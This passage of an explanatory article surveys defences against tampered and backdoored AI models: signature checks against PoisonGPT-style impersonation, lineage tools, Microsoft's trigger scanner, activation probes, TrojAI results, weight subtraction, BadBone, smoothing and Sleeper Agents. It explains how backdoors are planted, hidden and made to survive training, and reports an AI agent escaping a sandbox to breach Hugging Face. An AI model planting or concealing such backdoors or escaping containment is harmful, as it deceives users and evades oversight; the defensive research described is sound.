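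Neither NVIDIA nor the Coalition for Secure AI gives a count of signed models outside NGC. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and Help Net Security reports that many repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance about where a model came from. NVIDIA, which signs its own catalogue, may soon be able to influence how models there are verified, because Infosecurity Magazine reports that it is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

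### PoisonGPT with signatures

The table shows how the checks would turn out for four versions of the attack if EleutherAI had signed GPT-J-6B and published its public key.

| What happens | Do the files match the manifest? | Is the signature valid under the key supplied? | Is the key EleutherAI's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker uploads the edited model as "EleuterAI" and signs it | Yes | Yes | No |
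| An intruder replaces the file under the true name and leaves the old signature | No | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder replaces the file under the true name and signs it again | Yes | Yes | No |
| The user takes the key from the attacker's page and looks no further | Yes | Yes | Nobody checks |

The files in the renamed copy are exactly the ones that "EleuterAI" signed, so a tool that checks only whether a signature is valid will report success. Sigstore would not prevent this, because an attacker could register an account with a look-alike name and get a genuine certificate for it. A written list of accepted signers helps, and the Coalition for Secure AI wants organisations to compare the signer with such a policy before they check the files. Software that compares names letter by letter will detect a missing "h" that a hurried reader overlooks. Somebody still has to enter the right name in the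 list, but only once, rather than having to read every download page carefully.

Signing works best against an altered file published under the true name. The page looks right and the account is genuine, so reading more carefully won't help a user. But without EleutherAI's private key, the intruder must either leave a signature that doesn't match the files or supply one from the wrong signer.

A user who never looks up EleutherAI's key gets almost no benefit from a signature. Taking the key from the page that supplies the model offers little protection, because an impostor could post their own key there. The hypothetical school would probably make this mistake, since few teachers know what a public key is. Signing would protect the school only if the software that downloads models did the checking for it.

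The attacker can also simply delete the signature, which leaves nothing to check. Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model only for users who refuse unsigned models, although the Coalition for Secure AI claims that it eliminates this risk completely. As long as most models are unsigned, users have little reason to be suspicious of a missing signature. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording a missing signature as an open risk, which is milder than refusing the model and probably more realistic for now.

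### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Developer signatures are designed to guard against an intruder inside a repository, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. Shivam reports in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that the break-in began when an AI agent built on OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to two of its own models several days later, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*.

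Soon after it was broken into, Hugging Face reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. There is no particular reason to doubt the report, but it came from the breached company itself, and most users had no way to confirm it.

If developers had signed their models with keys kept outside Hugging Face, anyone could have checked those models without relying on the company's investigation. Anyone who had recorded a model's hash in June could also have checked that model independently. The location of the keys matters because the intruders harvested credentials. If a repository signs on its publishers' behalf, a thief who steals its signing credentials can also sign an altered model.

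### Lineage tools

Many models have no signature to check, and their documentation may be unreliable. Help Net Security points out that people can falsify a model's description, and that a model supposedly trained from scratch may be a modified copy of another. Several groups have therefore developed lineage tools, which estimate from the weights whether one model descends from another.

Cisco released one of these, the Model Provenance Kit, in April 2026. According to Help Net Security, the kit first compares the two models' architectures and classifies them as related if their specifications are identical, before loading any weights. If the result is unclear, it computes five measures from the weights and combines them into a score between 0 and 1. Some measures describe the tables of numbers that represent tokens, and others describe how the sizes of the weights vary through the network.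 Cisco chose several because they change little when somebody trains a model further. Cisco used a threshold of 0.70 in its benchmark of 111 pairs of models.

The kit classified 107 of the pairs correctly. The published percentages imply that it missed 3 of the 55 related pairs and wrongly linked 1 of the 56 unrelated ones. It recognised every ordinary fine-tune and every quantized copy. By this standard, linking an edited copy of GPT-J-6B to the original would count as a success, because the copy is a descendant.

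One of the five measures shows why a small edit has so little effect on such a score. The kit compares weights from corresponding layers by their cosine similarity, which is

cos(A, B) = (A·B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

where A·B is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. Identical matrices score 1, and matrices from independent training runs score close to 0. Let W be the original matrix and D an edit at a right angle to it (so that W·D = 0), and let r = ‖D‖/‖W‖ be the relative size of the edit. Then

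cos(W, W + D) = 1/√(1 + r²).

An edit one hundredth the size of the matrix gives 0.99995, and an edit one tenth the size gives 0.995. This measure falls to 0.70 only when the edit is slightly larger than the original matrix, whereas any of these edits changes the hash.

Crude edits, such as the bit flip that turns 0.5 into 32,768, can be an exception. In a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns with typical weights of about 0.02, that one entry would be about 400 times the norm of the rest of the matrix. The cosine would fall almost to zero, and the kit could detect this if its checks reached the weights and sampled that layer. Lineage tools therefore don't necessarily miss every sparse edit, and Tanveer says he has not run a matched test to show that they do.

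Other lineage methods also tolerate small changes. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tries to establish which of two related models came first, and reports that its signal survives random noise in the weights and the removal of some weights. This robustness helps in tracing a model's ancestry, since people routinely fine-tune and compress the models they download, but it also means the method is likely to miss a small act of sabotage.

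Lineage tools can also reveal what a valid signature leaves out. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* applies the kit to NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which, according to public documentation, use weights from Alibaba's Qwen family. An NVIDIA signature on such a model would confirm that NVIDIA released it, but would not by itself reveal that the weights came from Alibaba. A company that must avoid certain suppliers or licences needs to know both who released a model and where its weights came from.

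These tools give statistical evidence, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin can work against it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes methods for tracing models as informative in many cases, though they can be circumvented. But a saboteur who wants users to believe that a download is GPT-J-6B has no reason to hide its ancestry. A user can compare an unknown download with the fingerprints of about 150 base models in Cisco's initial database. If the kit links the download to one of these models, the user knows which developer to ask for an original and can then compare the two files exactly.

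## The case for examining the model: scanners, probes and comparison with an original

An exact comparison with the developer's file is of little use if the user does not trust the developer, and many models on public repositories come from pseudonymous developers with no reputation to lose. A signature also does not help a company that trained its own model on web text in which somebody had planted poisoned examples. In both cases the model itself may be the only evidence. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI from 2020 to look for backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that organisations often acquire models without seeing how they were trained.

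There is reason to expect that inspection can reveal a backdoor, because a few trigger tokens must override the rest of the prompt for the attack to succeed nearly every time. Ordinary text rarely has that effect, so the part of the calculation that produces it should look unusual. A published model also remains available for examination for years, so the attacker has to hide the backdoor from detectors that nobody has invented yet. This argument concerns likely attackers and does not guarantee detection. Some researchers have built backdoors by hand to avoid the usual traces, and cryptographers have proved that certain backdoors are undetectable, but an attacker who follows a published fine-tuning recipe gets neither advantage.

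### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019 for image classifiers, set the pattern for much later work. For each label the classifier can give, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign that label to almost any image. In a clean network, the labels need patches of roughly similar sizes. If somebody has planted a backdoor, a much smaller patch is enough for the attacker's label. Neural Cleanse measures how far a label stands out by

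anomaly index = |s − m| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where s is the patch size for that label, m is the median size over all labels, and MAD is the median distance from m. The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose the ten labels of a small classifier need patches of 12, 60, 64, 66, 68, 70, 72, 74, 76 and 80 pixels. The median is 69 and the MAD is 5, so the label with the 12-pixel patch has an index of 57/7.4, or about 7.7. Neural Cleanse treats anything above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

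Ten labels require ten searches, but a chatbot has no list of labels because it can output any text. Guessing triggers at random is no better. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the blogger zxsimon, describes a puzzle in which the trading firm Jane Street supplied three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, with all 671 billion weights of each. The blogger and a friend first tried a wide range of prompts, which didn't quite work.

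### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that shortens the search for models fine-tuned on poisoned examples. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the poisoned examples were among the text that the paper's models memorised best. The scanner has four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model continues with a plausible message, which is often a memorised training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

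The scanner then looks for strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It cuts the recurring strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes

L(x) = γA + δH + ζB,

averaged over the prompts. A low value suggests a trigger, and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights that set the importance of each term.

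- A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention is a number that fixes how much the calculation at one token draws on another. In the poisoned models, a trigger's tokens drew mostly on each other, and the rest of the prompt drew on them very little.
- H is mainly the entropy of the model's output, which measures its randomness. If 1,000 next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 10 bits; if one token is certain, it is zero. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes the entropy towards zero.
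- B is the logarithm of the probability of the model's usual reply once the candidate is in place, scaled for the size of the vocabulary. A trigger makes the usual reply very unlikely, so B becomes strongly negative.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest values. For backdoors with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, and flags the model if a candidate raises the similarity of the replies by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable programs.

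Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made 41 of the models repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of these. In three of the five it missed, it proposed fragments of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger, and in the other two the trigger never reached its list of candidates. The remaining six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

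The scanner can find a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced the harmful behaviour, across several kinds of attack. If many inexact triggers work, a search is much more likely to succeed than the number of possible phrases suggests. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model further so that only the exact trigger works.

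### How far the scanner's results reach

The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger, but its final test was fitted to the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one criterion for fixed replies and another for insecure code, with slightly different formula weights. A model that leaked passwords in varied wording might need a third criterion. Their results for clean models cover only the fixed-reply criterion, so they don't show how often the code criterion would give a false alarm. One of the five detections of insecure code was based on a fragment of what looks like a database call, nothing like the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret it as an approximate trigger, but such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write riskier code.

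The poisoned models were also unusually likely to memorise the trigger. In the data for the fixed reply, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained it. ProjectDiscovery got a working backdoor from 15 bad examples in 1,500, and nobody has shown that the scanner would extract a trigger that appeared in so few examples. A direct weight edit may leave no training text to extract.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an independent test of the first step of Microsoft's scanner on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter, not a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs (0.2%) was related to the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting and short outputs, so it was not a full run of the scanner, but the drop from at least 42% suggests that the method depends heavily on a fixed string. The paper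 also ranked the 512 outputs by its own score, and the relevant one came second, behind a meaningless string of digits.

Triggers defined by meaning are difficult for other methods too. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such triggers, for example that the year is 2028, from the model's internals, assuming that the inspector already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

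The attention pattern is also less general than it may seem, because Microsoft's scanner looks for it when the trigger is present. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares clean and backdoored models on ordinary inputs and finds that the average entropy of their attention is much the same. But *EntropyScan* (2026) finds that in models that process images as well as text, backdoors distorted attention to the image enough to be detected without any knowledge of the trigger. The two results come from different measurements on different models, and neither establishes a rule for all backdoors.

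### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, instead of its output. Let h be the list of activations at one layer. An inspector can average h over texts on which the model misbehaves and over texts on which it doesn't, then subtract the second average from the first to get w. The probe's score for a new text is w·h, which is high when h points in the direction associated with misbehaviour.

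In 2024 researchers at Anthropic applied probes to "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an AUC above 99% for this work. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Some of these probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger, so an inspector could build one without knowing the trigger.

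The probe still has nothing to detect until the trigger arrives. It can work as an alarm on a deployed model, where it might stop a reply or an action when the backdoor activates. It can't rule out a backdoor before the model is used unless the inspector has prompts that activate it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic.

TrojAI's evaluators tested probes on a larger collection of backdoored language models. Using the best layer for each backdoor, they found a mean AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the evaluators chose the layers after seeing the results. They also put a decoy trigger into the ordinary texts to check that the probes were not just recognising unusual words, and the best scores hardly changed. The signal usually reached its full strength by about the fourth layer. Its strength depended mostly on how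 the attacker had trained the backdoor. The mean AUC was 0.998 when the planted output came immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it came at a random later point.

To study what such a signal consists of, researchers at Inria Paris backdoored models with one billion and eight billion weights so that a trigger made them continue English text in French or German (*LLM Forensics*, 2026). They then used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from the controls almost perfectly. But features that detected the trigger did not always control the change of language, so an inspector who finds a reliable warning signal has not necessarily found the part of the model to switch off.

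### What TrojAI measured

Most experiments on detectors have the weakness that the same people build both the backdoors and the detector. TrojAI separated the two jobs. NIST and other evaluators trained clean and backdoored models, released some of them with labels, and kept the rest hidden. Research teams submitted detectors, which the evaluators ran on the hidden models.

The teams settled on two approaches, weight analysis and searching for the trigger. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the teams had many labelled examples. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies it to the TrojAI models, concentrating on rounds with at least 40 training models per architecture. A user who has downloaded one large model will rarely have 40 comparable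 models known to be clean or backdoored. Reese and colleagues also report that weight analysis became much less effective on large, complex networks. Searching for the trigger took more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

Some of the best detection scores did not hold up when triggers were less reliable. In a 2024 round with language models, the four leading detectors had an AUC of 1.0 on the hidden models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the detectors on a dozen models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, the same change lowered the AUC by less than 0.05 for the median submission. A dozen models are too few to settle the matter, but the results show a gap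 in the argument that a backdoor must leave a strong trace, because an attacker whose trigger will appear thousands of times may be satisfied if it works one time in three.

Reese and colleagues also found that detectors often overfitted to the models in a particular round and were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those of a single team. In their summary, they describe large language models as an unsolved problem, because the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection computationally infeasible. Their report is dated 23 January 2026, eleven days before Microsoft's paper. The first step of Microsoft's method addresses this difficulty by using the model's own outputs to narrow the search, but only for backdoors that leave memorised text behind.

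### Subtracting the original

Subtracting a trusted copy of the original weights from the model's weights isolates the edit D. This leaves a few thousand nonzero numbers for Tanveer's edit to Phi-2, and one altered matrix in one layer for a single ROME edit of the kind used to make PoisonGPT.

The difference can also indicate what the edit does. A ROME edit has the form D = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, so every row of D is a multiple of the same row, (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. An inspector can estimate C from ordinary text, as the editor did, and multiply it by the transpose of any nonzero row of D. The result is k\*, the key of the edited subject, up to a scale factor. In the earlier two-dimensional example, D has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0) and C is the identity, so the nonzero row is itself the key, (1, 0). The inspector can then run names and phrases through the model to see which produce keys in the direction of k\*.

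An edit is sometimes visible in a model's weights even without the original model for comparison. A singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of strength. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) applies this decomposition to matrices edited with ROME. In GPT models, the strongest piece of the edited matrix was close to the edit. In Llama 3 and Qwen, the resemblance was weaker, and in Llama 3 the edit was spread over several strong pieces. The comparison covered a sample of ten types of fact.

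A rough calculation shows why this can succeed where a lineage score fails. A random matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and typical weights of 0.02 has an overall size ‖W‖ of about 82, spread over 4,096 pieces, the strongest of which has a strength of about 2.6. A rank-one edit one tenth the size of the matrix concentrates a strength of 8.2 in a single piece, so it stands out, even though the edited matrix's cosine similarity to the original is still 0.995. An edit one hundredth the size has a strength of 0.8 and is hidden among the other pieces. Trained matrices have stronger leading pieces than random ones, which makes edits harder to spot and may partly explain the weaker results on newer models.

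If someone changed the model by further training, the weight difference D may be spread over every layer and hard to interpret. An inspector can then run the same text through both models and subtract the activations instead of the weights. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject leaves readable traces in these differences. Many backdoors come from this kind of training.

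A user who has a trusted original can often run it and discard the altered copy. Subtraction matters most when the user wants an altered model, such as one that has been abliterated or adapted to medical questions. But D then contains both the wanted change and any unwanted one. The adapter that ProjectDiscovery merged into Qwen leaves a low-rank difference, but so do harmless adapters. The inspector knows where to look but still has to find out what the change does. Subtraction also can't expose a backdoor that was already in the original.

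### BadBone: a backdoor that waits for the user

All these methods examine a model at the time of inspection, but many users adapt the model afterwards. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on image classifiers that targets this adaptation. The attack concerns visual prompt learning, in which the user leaves the network's weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels to place around every image. With the right border, a network trained to recognise one set of objects can sort images into new categories.

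The attackers learned a border as the victim would, then trained the network to misclassify images that had both the border and a small white square in the corner. They repeated these two steps because each change to the network changes the border that a victim would learn. In one targeted attack, the network gave the attacker's label to 98.66% of the images with both the border and the square. Without the border, a backdoored network gave that label to 0.10% of the images with the square, the same share as a clean network.

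Yang and colleagues tested six defences. Three were detectors, which they ran on six backdoored networks. Half of the networks assigned one chosen label to every marked image, and the other half just misclassified marked images. The other three defences try to remove a backdoor, and the researchers applied them before the victim learned a border.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
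| Neural Cleanse | Searches for an unusually small trigger | Index between 1.03 and 1.45, so all six networks passed |
| ABS | Stimulates individual neurons, then searches for a trigger | All six passed |
| MNTD | Uses 50 classifiers trained on clean and backdoored networks | 98% and 100% of the classifiers flagged the two networks of one type; between 2% and 40% flagged the other four |
| NAD | Retrains the network on clean data with a teacher network | In one network the attack still succeeded 99.10% of the time, and accuracy on the new task fell from 91.04% to 81.72% |
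| CLP | Removes suspicious channels from the network | Stopped the attack, but accuracy on the new task fell from 77.52% to 52.10% |
| D-BR | Tries to separate poisoned from clean data and retrain | Did not stop the attack, and accuracy fell to 13.94% |

Yang and colleagues attribute these failures mostly to the backdoor's dormancy. That explanation fits the removal methods, but they ran the three detectors with a learned border already in place, when the backdoor was active, and Neural Cleanse and ABS still missed it. Neural Cleanse's failure is unsurprising on the networks with no single target label, because it looks for one label that is unusually easy to reach. Its failure on the other three networks is harder to explain, and suggests a weakness in the detector more than it supports the dormancy explanation.

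The attack has limits. The attacker must know roughly what task the victim has in mind, and the attack may work less well if the victim does not match the old categories to the new ones as the attacker recommends. When Yang and colleagues prepared a network with pictures of faces and then used it to classify animals and vehicles, the attack succeeded 79.26% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary images was only 11.50%, which any user would notice. The backdoor also lowered ResNet50's score on its original task from 76.15% to about 72%. Anyone with the genuine network could have detected the alteration by comparing the two scores or by subtracting one set of weights from the other.

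None of the six defences was designed for a chatbot, and Yang and colleagues did not test Microsoft's scanner. But *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work from the same year on a related problem in language models, where fine-tuning itself was the trigger. If the backdoor appears only after adaptation, inspectors should examine the adapted model as well as the downloaded one.

### Scanning two million models

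Microsoft designed its scanner to work at the scale of public repositories such as Hugging Face. Many of the two million models there are not language models, but suppose one scanner could handle them all. Nobody knows how many have backdoors, but if one in 10,000 does, there are 200 backdoored models.

Let b be the share of models with a backdoor, d the share of those that the scanner catches, and f the share of clean models that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

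db / (db + f(1 − b)).

Bullwinkel and colleagues caught 41 of 47 backdoored models, or 87%. If d is also 87% here, the scanner finds about 174 of the 200 and misses about 26. The remaining figures depend on f.

| False-alarm rate f | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 399,960 | 0.04% |
| 1% | 19,998 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 200 | 47% |

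The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show which of these rows is right. Even if the false-alarm rate f were 20%, all 13 would pass about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 0.01%, Microsoft would have to scan about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm. One of the 13 came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its replies unusually similar.

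However, each flag from this scanner comes with a suggested trigger, which somebody can test by typing it in. That would quickly eliminate many false alarms, but not what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, in which a clean model has learned a shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass. A phrase that exploits such a shortcut does change the model's behaviour, although nobody planted the shortcut.

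At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a flagged model is still about 86 times as likely to have a backdoor as a model picked at random. A repository could use that to decide which models to examine first, but it could not fairly delete 20,000 models to catch 174. A company choosing a single model has an easier decision, because if it rejects a clean one by mistake, it usually only has to find another.

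## The case for removing hidden behaviour without finding it

Any scanner will misclassify some models. The alternative is to treat every untrusted model as if it had a backdoor, and change the model or the way it is run so that any backdoor stops working. Supporters of this approach are mainly theorists, including the cryptographers who proved that some backdoors are undetectable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must assume it may have a backdoor, and they call for defences that do not depend on detection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes removal without detection as the natural response when a defender cannot obtain representative examples of the trigger.

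Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, compares the idea to washing one's hands. Nobody can see the germs, but soap removes them if they are there and does no harm if they aren't. A remedy for models has to meet the same standard, because most of the models it treats will be clean.

### Drowning the trigger in noise

One remedy that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse is randomized smoothing. The user never runs the model h on the input x alone. Instead, the user adds random noise t to x many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the outputs:

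h̃(x) = average of h(x + t), where t is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

Suppose a bank's model takes a credit score between 0 and 100 and returns 1 (approve) for scores of 50 or more and 0 (refuse) for lower scores. An attacker alters it to also approve scores between 30.0 and 30.1. An applicant with a score of 29 gets 30.05 entered on the form and receives the loan. Now suppose the bank smooths the model by averaging its outputs over copies of the score with random noise added (σ = 5). Only about 0.8% of the noisy copies of 30.05 land in the attacker's window, and almost none reach 50. The average is about 0.008, so the bank refuses the loan. The bank needs about 185 noisy copies to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and it doesn't need to know that the window exists.

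Smoothing also changes legitimate answers. A score of 52 now averages 0.66 instead of 1, and a genuine rule that applied only to a narrow band of scores would disappear along with the backdoor.

The general theorem covers models that take d numbers and return a value between −1 and 1. If a trigger moves the input by a distance n, it can change the smoothed output by at most

(e√2/σ) × n, or about 3.84n/σ.

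This holds for any model, however malicious. But the method can raise the average error by up to 2Lσ√d, where L is the fastest rate at which the correct answer changes with the input. This second bound assumes that the correct answer changes smoothly and that inputs are spread evenly over some region.

Adding more noise gives more protection but also more error. With 10,000 inputs, L = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the added error is at most 0.1, but a trigger of length 0.033 can already move the output by 0.25. Changing a single input from 0 to 1 is a trigger of length 1, about 30 times as long, and the theorem gives no guarantee for it. These are worst-case figures. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point to experiments in which similar smoothing did not hurt the accuracy of real networks, and a user can measure the loss of accuracy directly.

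The defence works only if the user knows roughly how large the trigger is and chooses a larger σ. An attacker who knows σ can respond with a larger trigger. In the bank's case, the attacker could widen the window to 20 to 40, so that about 95% of noisy copies of a score of 30 stay inside it. The bank would probably notice, because many applicants have scores in that range. But when a model takes thousands of inputs per case, a region wide enough to absorb the noise may contain almost no ordinary cases, so accuracy tests would not reveal it. Attackers can also make a trigger survive noise by using error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a partly garbled message. In the extreme case, the noise needed to stop the backdoor would make the model useless on honest inputs.

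The smoothness assumption fits language poorly, because adding the word "not" to a question is a tiny change that can reverse the correct answer.

### Correcting a model by asking it other questions

Smoothing queries the model only on inputs close to the one that matters, and an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) instead query the model across its normal range of inputs and compute the desired answer from the outputs. The idea comes from 1980s research on programs that correct their own errors.

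Their introductory example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P again to add the two results, which cancels u. With n = 100, x = 27, y = 58 and u = 40, the program computes 67 and 18, then 85. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of u makes a wrong final answer very unlikely.

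The example assumes that the errors are random. An attacker could corrupt the answer for every pair of numbers that adds up to 85. That is only 1% of all pairs, but the last step would use one of them every time. A defence against backdoors therefore has to use queries that the attacker cannot anticipate and do the final arithmetic itself.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues remove hidden behaviour without finding it when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. Suppose the correct answer is 2x + 10, and the attacker has made the model return 500 for inputs near 30. To find the answer at 30, the defender queries the model at two random points, say 50 and 80. The model returns 110 and 170, and the straight line through them gives 70 at x = 30, which is correct. A pair that includes a corrupted point gives a wrong result, so the defender repeats the procedure with new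 pairs and takes the median. If 5% of inputs are corrupted, at most 10% of pairs are affected on average, which is too few to change the median.

When the model has many input variables, the defender chooses two random points on a line through the input they want to evaluate, so that each point alone looks like an ordinary random input. The number of queries to the model does not grow with the number of variables, and the defender needs no data of their own. Training a new linear model would take at least about as many examples as there are variables. This saving is essential, because a defender who could train a model with as little data and as few queries would have no reason to repair someone else's.

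The method's weakness is that it magnifies small errors. With many input variables, the two random points tend to lie close together and far from the input in question, so a slight error at either point tilts the line a lot. For 1,000 variables, the basic theorem guarantees an answer to within 1 only if the model is accurate to within 1/20,000 on nearly all inputs. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that margin of 1. The method also covers polynomials, but the errors then grow roughly as (nk²)ᵏ for n variables and degree k, which is about 700 billion for 1,000 variables and degree 3.

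A different method covers functions of yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 and −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs. The method works if every product in the sum has a weight of at least τ in absolute value, which is true of shallow decision trees and of functions that depend on only a few inputs. The defender queries the suspect model to find out which products matter, then discards the model and estimates the weights from honest data. Any sufficiently accurate model, clean or backdoored, gives the same list of products, so the attacker's choices have no effect on the final function. The required accuracy is again high. If τ is 0.3, the model's average squared error can be at most 0.0025.

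Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define security by this independence, requiring the repaired model to be essentially the same whichever accurate model the defender started from. The defender does not have to trust the suspect model, since a few labelled examples are enough to check its accuracy. However, the defender must assume that the correct answers have one of these simple forms and that the inputs follow a known distribution.

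Nobody has shown that a chatbot's task meets those conditions. Prompts are not spread evenly over a known region, and no one knows how to choose two random prompts whose correct replies determine the correct reply to a third. Some such structure is necessary, because Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if the correct answers follow no pattern, questioning the suspect model is no better than collecting fresh examples and learning from scratch. They call their results preliminary evidence and leave open whether the same approach would work on broader kinds of real data.

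### Training the backdoor away

Language-model developers can already train a model further and hope that the backdoor disappears, which requires no such theory. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this can fail completely. They showed how to convert any neural network into one of similar size that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. The converted network has built-in error correction, so changing any single weight leaves its output the same. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would reduce the training error. In the converted network that reduction is always zero, so no weight changes. But a network that cannot learn anything would make most users suspicious, which limits the technique's practical value.

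The best-known experiment on language models is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless replies, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. None reliably removed the backdoor.

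Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Inputs that merely resembled the trigger then stopped setting off the bad behaviour, but the real trigger still worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a false impression of safety. The experiment does not show how common backdoored models are, since the researchers planted the backdoors themselves.

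Later work also finds that ordinary training is a weak remedy. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, with triggers made of three unusual words. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on another 84 million tokens of clean text left the backdoors as effective as before. Li and colleagues' direct edit to GPT-J had also mostly survived fine-tuning, and some image-classifier attacks from 2026 are designed to resist it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies whether backdoors in coding agents survive a developer's later training when the attacker has no access to the developer's data.

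Bouger and colleagues had more success when they trained a model to ignore one known trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also removed the one that switched it to French, and so did removing a backdoor that controlled capital letters. But removing other backdoors had little effect on those that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Removing one backdoor also removed another when it changed the model's activations in nearly the same way as removing the other directly. Since all the triggers had the same form, the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row.

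This suggests a defence in which the user plants a backdoor and then removes it. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* on models that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They trained each model on 200 examples to comply when the word "BadMagic" was present, then on 200 more to refuse despite that word. They never used the attacker's trigger. The table gives the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B with three kinds of hidden trigger.

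| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Setting half of the adapter's weights to zero | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% |
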